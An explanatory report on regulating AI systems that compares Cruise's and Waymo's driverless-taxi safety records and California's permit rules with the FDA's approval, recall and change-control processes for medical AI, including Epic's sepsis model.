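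On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met officials the next day and played a video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Its outside lawyers later concluded that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

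The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states too. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

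California's permit system clearly took Cruise's cars off the state's streets, since the company had kept operating for three weeks after the collision. The system's role in General Motors' decision more than a year later is less clear, because General Motors also cited the time and money it would need to compete.

Nobody can say whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed for a fair comparison.

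### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

Waymo does publish its mileage, and it has grown enough for the figures to be informative. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week in ten cities, according to the Miami Herald.

Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that means

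$$271.3 \times 3.77 = 1{,}023 \quad\text{and}\quad 271.3 \times 0.67 = 182$$

crashes, or 841 fewer for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. A count of 182 could easily have been anywhere from 156 to 210 by chance, so the reduction lies between about 79% and 85% if the human rate is right. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

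The next table shows injury crashes by type. The intervals come from the standard formula for random counts and treat the human figures as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
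| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over the one behind.

Waymo's employees did this analysis, using a method they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, so the company can't omit crashes without risking penalties like those Cruise faced. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, and the crash rate for human drivers depends on several adjustments. Waymo raises that rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and it gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most.

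Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, provide an independent check. They read the federal report on each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), very close to Waymo's own result.

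The two analyses agree less well in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's figures and 76% fewer on the IIHS's. The number of injuries avoided is much less certain than the percentage reduction.

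Waymo has an advantage in injuries partly because about half of its cars in the institute's sample were empty. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on the federal reports. Waymo (2024) describes a study it did with Swiss Re, which insures insurers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would be expected to cause 78 and 26 (Human Progress' *Waymo Is Safer than Even the Most Advanced Human-Driven Vehicles*). Because there were only two injury claims, the 92% reduction in those claims has a wide interval, roughly 72% to 99%. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars with features such as automatic braking.

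Waymo's cars are compared with an average that includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. The comparison therefore shows that the cars are safer than the drivers they share the road with, but not that they drive as well as an attentive person could. It also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to compare.

### School buses, floods and closed freeways

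Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on November 17 and believed its cars now handled such situations better than people do. The Austin school district then told NHTSA about five more incidents that month. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and said that most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

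Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 because they might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo filed two new recalls within days (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

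Other faults appeared as the service grew. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, and 3,791 in May 2026 after an empty car drove onto a flooded road. Federal investigators are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

A recall of this kind usually means new software, so it is cheap and the cars can often stay in service. But the school bus and freeway cases suggest that officials need to check whether the new software has worked. In the school bus case, complaints from schools were more useful than crash reports, which would not have revealed the problem because Waymo reported no collisions.

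### What the permits cost

Until about 2022, the technology and Waymo's own caution seem to have limited the company more than permits did. Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and couldn't charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost five years later. But it also expanded slowly in Arizona, which has no comparable series of permits. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, yet drove only 0.33 million driverless miles there in 2021 and 0.45 million in 2022. In 2023, it drove 6.5 million.

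The clearest regulatory delay is the eight months Waymo waited, from December 2022 to August 2023, for the commission's permission to charge for driverless rides. Waymo could still offer the rides for free during that time.

Other places have not allowed driverless taxis at all. In early 2026 New York State still required a person at the wheel, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. Washington, D.C. hadn't yet authorised driverless service either.

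If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road causes injuries. The number of injury crashes that a delay fails to prevent is

$$M \times (r_h - r_w),$$

where $M$ is the number of driverless miles lost, in millions, and $r_h$ and $r_w$ are the crash rates of human drivers and Waymo. The difference between the rates is 3.10 on Waymo's figures and 1.21 on the institute's. Waymo has said that it drives over 4 million miles a week, and about 55% of its miles so far have been in California.

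| Delay | Miles lost | Injury crashes, IIHS rates | Injury crashes, Waymo's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months in San Francisco, at 2023 volumes | about 2 million | 2 | 6 |
| Eight months' delay to all later growth in California | about 77 million | 93 | 239 |
| One year without any Waymo service, at 4 million miles a week | 208 million | 252 | 645 |

The first two rows describe the same delay under different assumptions. The first is that Waymo soon caught up, and the second is that its California fleet has been eight months behind ever since. The first is probably closer to the truth, since Waymo could keep improving its software and driving in Phoenix while it waited.

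All three rows assume that each Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving. If half of Waymo's miles are empty and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the savings fall by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for trips that replace a human taxi, because taxis also drive empty between fares. The table also assumes that the cars were as safe in the past as they are now, but Waymo's injury crash rate in the institute's data was three times as high in 2023 as in 2024, based on only 14 crashes.

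A quicker decision would also have helped Cruise, which applied in the same month and got its answer on the same day. It might have had many more cars in San Francisco by the time people learned that the cars could drag a pedestrian.

### What the rules contributed

Waymo's figures don't show consistently better safety in California, which requires permits, than in states with lighter rules. Its cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix, 84% fewer in Austin and 87% fewer in Atlanta. This is weak evidence on whether the permits made the cars safer, because Waymo develops one driving system for every city, and any improvement California required would have benefited passengers in Texas too.

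Lighter rules seem to bring some services to market sooner. In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat and nobody at the wheel. Texas didn't yet require a driverless permit, because a law introducing one was signed that month but hadn't taken effect. In California, where Tesla hadn't applied for driverless permits, its employees drove. But Waymo opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles before Austin, and California still accounts for more than half of its miles. Waymo evidently found the large market worth the strict permits.

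In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver wasn't watching the road. Arizona's lighter rules are sometimes blamed for the death, but California's first stage of testing would also have allowed the car on the road with a safety driver. Uber had moved its cars to Arizona after refusing to apply for a California test permit, though it obtained that permit in 2017, a year before the crash.

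Waymo would probably have been careful anyway. It expanded slowly in Phoenix when little stopped it from going faster, and it publishes mileage that no federal rule requires. The permits may therefore be most useful for stopping less careful companies. Cruise is the best example, although comparing two companies can't prove much because they can differ in so many ways. Waymo's freeway recalls in November suggest that even a careful company responds quickly when it loses permission to drive somewhere.

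The reporting order has a different benefit. It lets outsiders check a company's safety claims. Without it, Teoh and colleagues would have had no national record of driverless crashes to study, though they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location. This would cost companies little because their cars already record every mile, and it would let a city see whether a new operator resembles Waymo or Cruise before the fleet grows.

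## Approval of medical AI in the United States

Companies need the US government's permission to sell medical AI, just as they need California's permission to run driverless taxis there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995. By September 2026 its public list had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters are in radiology, where software reads scans. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete.

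### Three routes to market

Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through *510(k) clearance*. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it takes the *De Novo* route and can then serve as a predicate for others. The FDA authorised IDx-DR this way in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*.

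The count in the table comes from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), which uses the FDA's list. The average times come from MedTech Dive and cover all medical devices in the first half of 2026, not only those with AI.

| Route | Evidence usually expected | AI devices on the list | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Performance tests, often on old patient data | 1,553 (96.2%) | about 156 days |
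| De Novo | Technical and clinical validation | 40 (2.5%) | FDA's goal is 150 days of its own time for 70% of requests |
| Premarket approval | Clinical studies of safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) | about 599 days |

The last average rose from about 402 days the year before because of a few outliers among only 23 approvals. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* is the source for the De Novo goal. It also lists the FDA's 2025 goal for 510(k) clearance as 112 days, including the time a company takes to answer questions.

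A 510(k) applicant can test its software on stored scans with known diagnoses instead of on new patients. This measures how often the software finds a tumour, but not whether doctors then make better decisions or patients live longer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search probably missed some trials, and software that only sharpens an image may not need one.

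Lunde also argues that the 510(k) route passes gaps in evidence from one device to the next, because a new device may rely on a predicate that nobody tested thoroughly. Small losses of quality could add up in the same way. If reviewers treated a program as equivalent when its tumour detection rate was up to one percentage point below its predicate's, the rate could fall by five points over five generations without any program failing its comparison.

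### Recalls and missing validation

If testing before sale is too weak, more faults should appear afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Companies began 79 (43%) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

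Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices by the clinical validation their makers had reported: none, a test on existing data or a prospective trial. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

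Factors other than missing validation could explain its correlation with recalls. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch early. But large companies also sell more copies, so more users can discover a fault. Some makers may also have validated their devices without mentioning it in the summary. And 27 of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which are more likely to come from a machine than from an algorithm.

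The last problem matters a great deal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43.

| Group | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
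| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but whether a device included hardware made a bigger difference. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The ratio is 1.3 instead of 3, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely.

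That estimate may be too low. The model controls for problems that users had reported, but if poor validation leads to recalls, it presumably does so by letting such problems through. The statistical method also shrinks weak associations towards zero. Validation probably prevents some recalls, but the data don't show whether it prevents a few or most of them.

The recall data also give little support to one of the remedies that Lee and colleagues propose, requiring prospective evaluation before sale. Among the recalled devices in their data, those tested in a prospective trial averaged as many recalls as those tested on old records. The case for some testing over none is stronger than the case for choosing prospective trials over tests on old records. Recalls are also a crude measure of quality, because a mediocre program may never be recalled.

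### Epic's sepsis model

The FDA does not review all medical software. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude certain programs that advise doctors, provided that the doctor can review the basis for the advice (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance.

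In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one.

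Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much better tool.

FDA review might not have caught this. Epic developed the model on records from three health care organisations, and the FDA's 2025 draft guidance suggests that three varied sites may be enough to validate a device. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to insist on testing at hospitals that played no part in the model's development. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that medical AI that performs well before sale "frequently" does worse in varied clinical settings.

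Epic rebuilt the model in 2022 so that hospitals could train it on their own patients' data. Like the face analysis companies, Epic changed its product after outside researchers published a bad result, though no law required it to. In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance making clear that it regards software that warns of sepsis as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised a rival's sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

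### When every improvement needs permission

Unlike a hip implant, AI software can improve every month after it is sold, as the developer adds data. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for important changes, so in practice makers have kept their algorithms "locked". 康 (2026), in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, points out that a company can't send hospitals a clinically significant change as a routine update. It must first judge whether the change affects safety, performance or intended use, and whether it must go back to the FDA.

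At the current average, a 510(k) clearance holds back an improvement for 156 days. If an update to a program that reads a million scans a year would prevent one missed finding in every thousand scans, waiting that long means about 430 more missed findings. But some updates make a program worse, and review may stop those. Let $q$ be the share of harmful updates, $h$ the harm each does per day, $D$ the number of days before anyone notices, $g$ the daily benefit of a good update and $W$ the wait. If review catches every harmful update, it does more good than harm when

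$$q\,h\,D > (1-q)\,g\,W.$$

Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. With $D = 458$, $W = 156$ and $h = g$, review is worthwhile only if more than 25% of updates are harmful. That threshold falls to about 3% if a bad update does ten times as much damage as a good one does good. With equal harm and benefit, it would rise to 84% if hospitals could spot a bad update within 30 days. The value of making companies wait therefore depends heavily on how quickly hospitals can detect a fault.

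In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers get planned changes authorised in advance, so that they would not have to wait for a review of each one. Congress authorised this approach in 2022. A maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe the final guidance the FDA issued in August 2025.

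The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had accepted with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one when tested on patients who were not in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

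Few companies have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that a maker must know in advance what it will want to change. A plan suits retraining on new scans, but the biggest improvements often come from methods that nobody foresaw. Some makers may change their devices so rarely or slightly that they don't need a plan.

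### What the FDA loosened and what it kept

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on advisory software and on wellness products. Its commissioner at the time, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor. It will also reduce its oversight of wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose.

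The FDA had defended the stricter policy as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition from a software industry coalition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that many existing policies remain and that the change is not fundamental. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, developers of software that interprets images or gives time-critical instructions should still expect oversight. A sepsis alarm would therefore probably still count as a device.

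In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) clearance. The exemption would have applied only to companies that already had clearance for a similar product, and it would have required them to monitor the new product after sale, disclose more about it and train users. Harrison.ai was in effect arguing that a company's record and monitoring can replace a review of each product.

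The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, and made the refusal final in September. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed the petition. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, sets out the agency's reasons. Over several years, the FDA had put every application for one type of radiology software on hold, at least partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. Some of the problems may have been in the paperwork rather than the software, but they undermine the idea that one clearance proves a company can test its next product properly.

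The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice a faulty program. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy. If the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, the mistake may take much longer to discover. Review before sale is most valuable in such cases, because $D$ in the formula above is long.

The American College of Radiology took a position between the two. It asked that any exemption cover fewer companies and devices, and require reports on exempt products to independent registries that track how AI performs (AuntMinnie, *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*).

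The loosening has therefore narrowed the range of software the FDA reviews much more than it has weakened the review itself. Epic's model was just outside that range, where developers don't have to show regulators an error rate before selling their software. The agency hasn't settled on an approach to generative AI, such as a chatbot that talks to patients. It had authorised no such device by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August, the FDA asked for comments on testing the competence of these devices, somewhat as medical boards assess clinicians.

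### Too little regulation or the wrong kind?

Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study, wants companies to test their tools on people first or receive approvals that "expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* warns that the growing regulatory burden keeps new companies out and concentrates the market. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would limit extra monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients.

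The evidence suggests that medical AI has the wrong kind of regulation rather than simply too little. The FDA makes a company wait about five months, a real drawback when the software could improve in the meantime, and its review usually doesn't show whether patients benefit. More of the same review would lengthen the wait without showing this. Dropping the review wouldn't show it either, because doctors can't see many of the errors and no general system exists to count them.

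Approvals that expire would address both problems. A company could start selling after a test on stored data, as it can now, but would then have to show how the device performs in hospitals not involved in its development. California's staged permits for driverless cars are based on a similar principle. Since 43% of the recalls came in a device's first year, even a short first approval would cover the period when many faults appear.

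Data on how well medical AI performs in real use is hard to collect. A hospital would have to record the software's conclusion and the patient's actual diagnosis, which sometimes becomes clear only years later, and a start-up with few customers would struggle to gather enough cases. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress later told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance.
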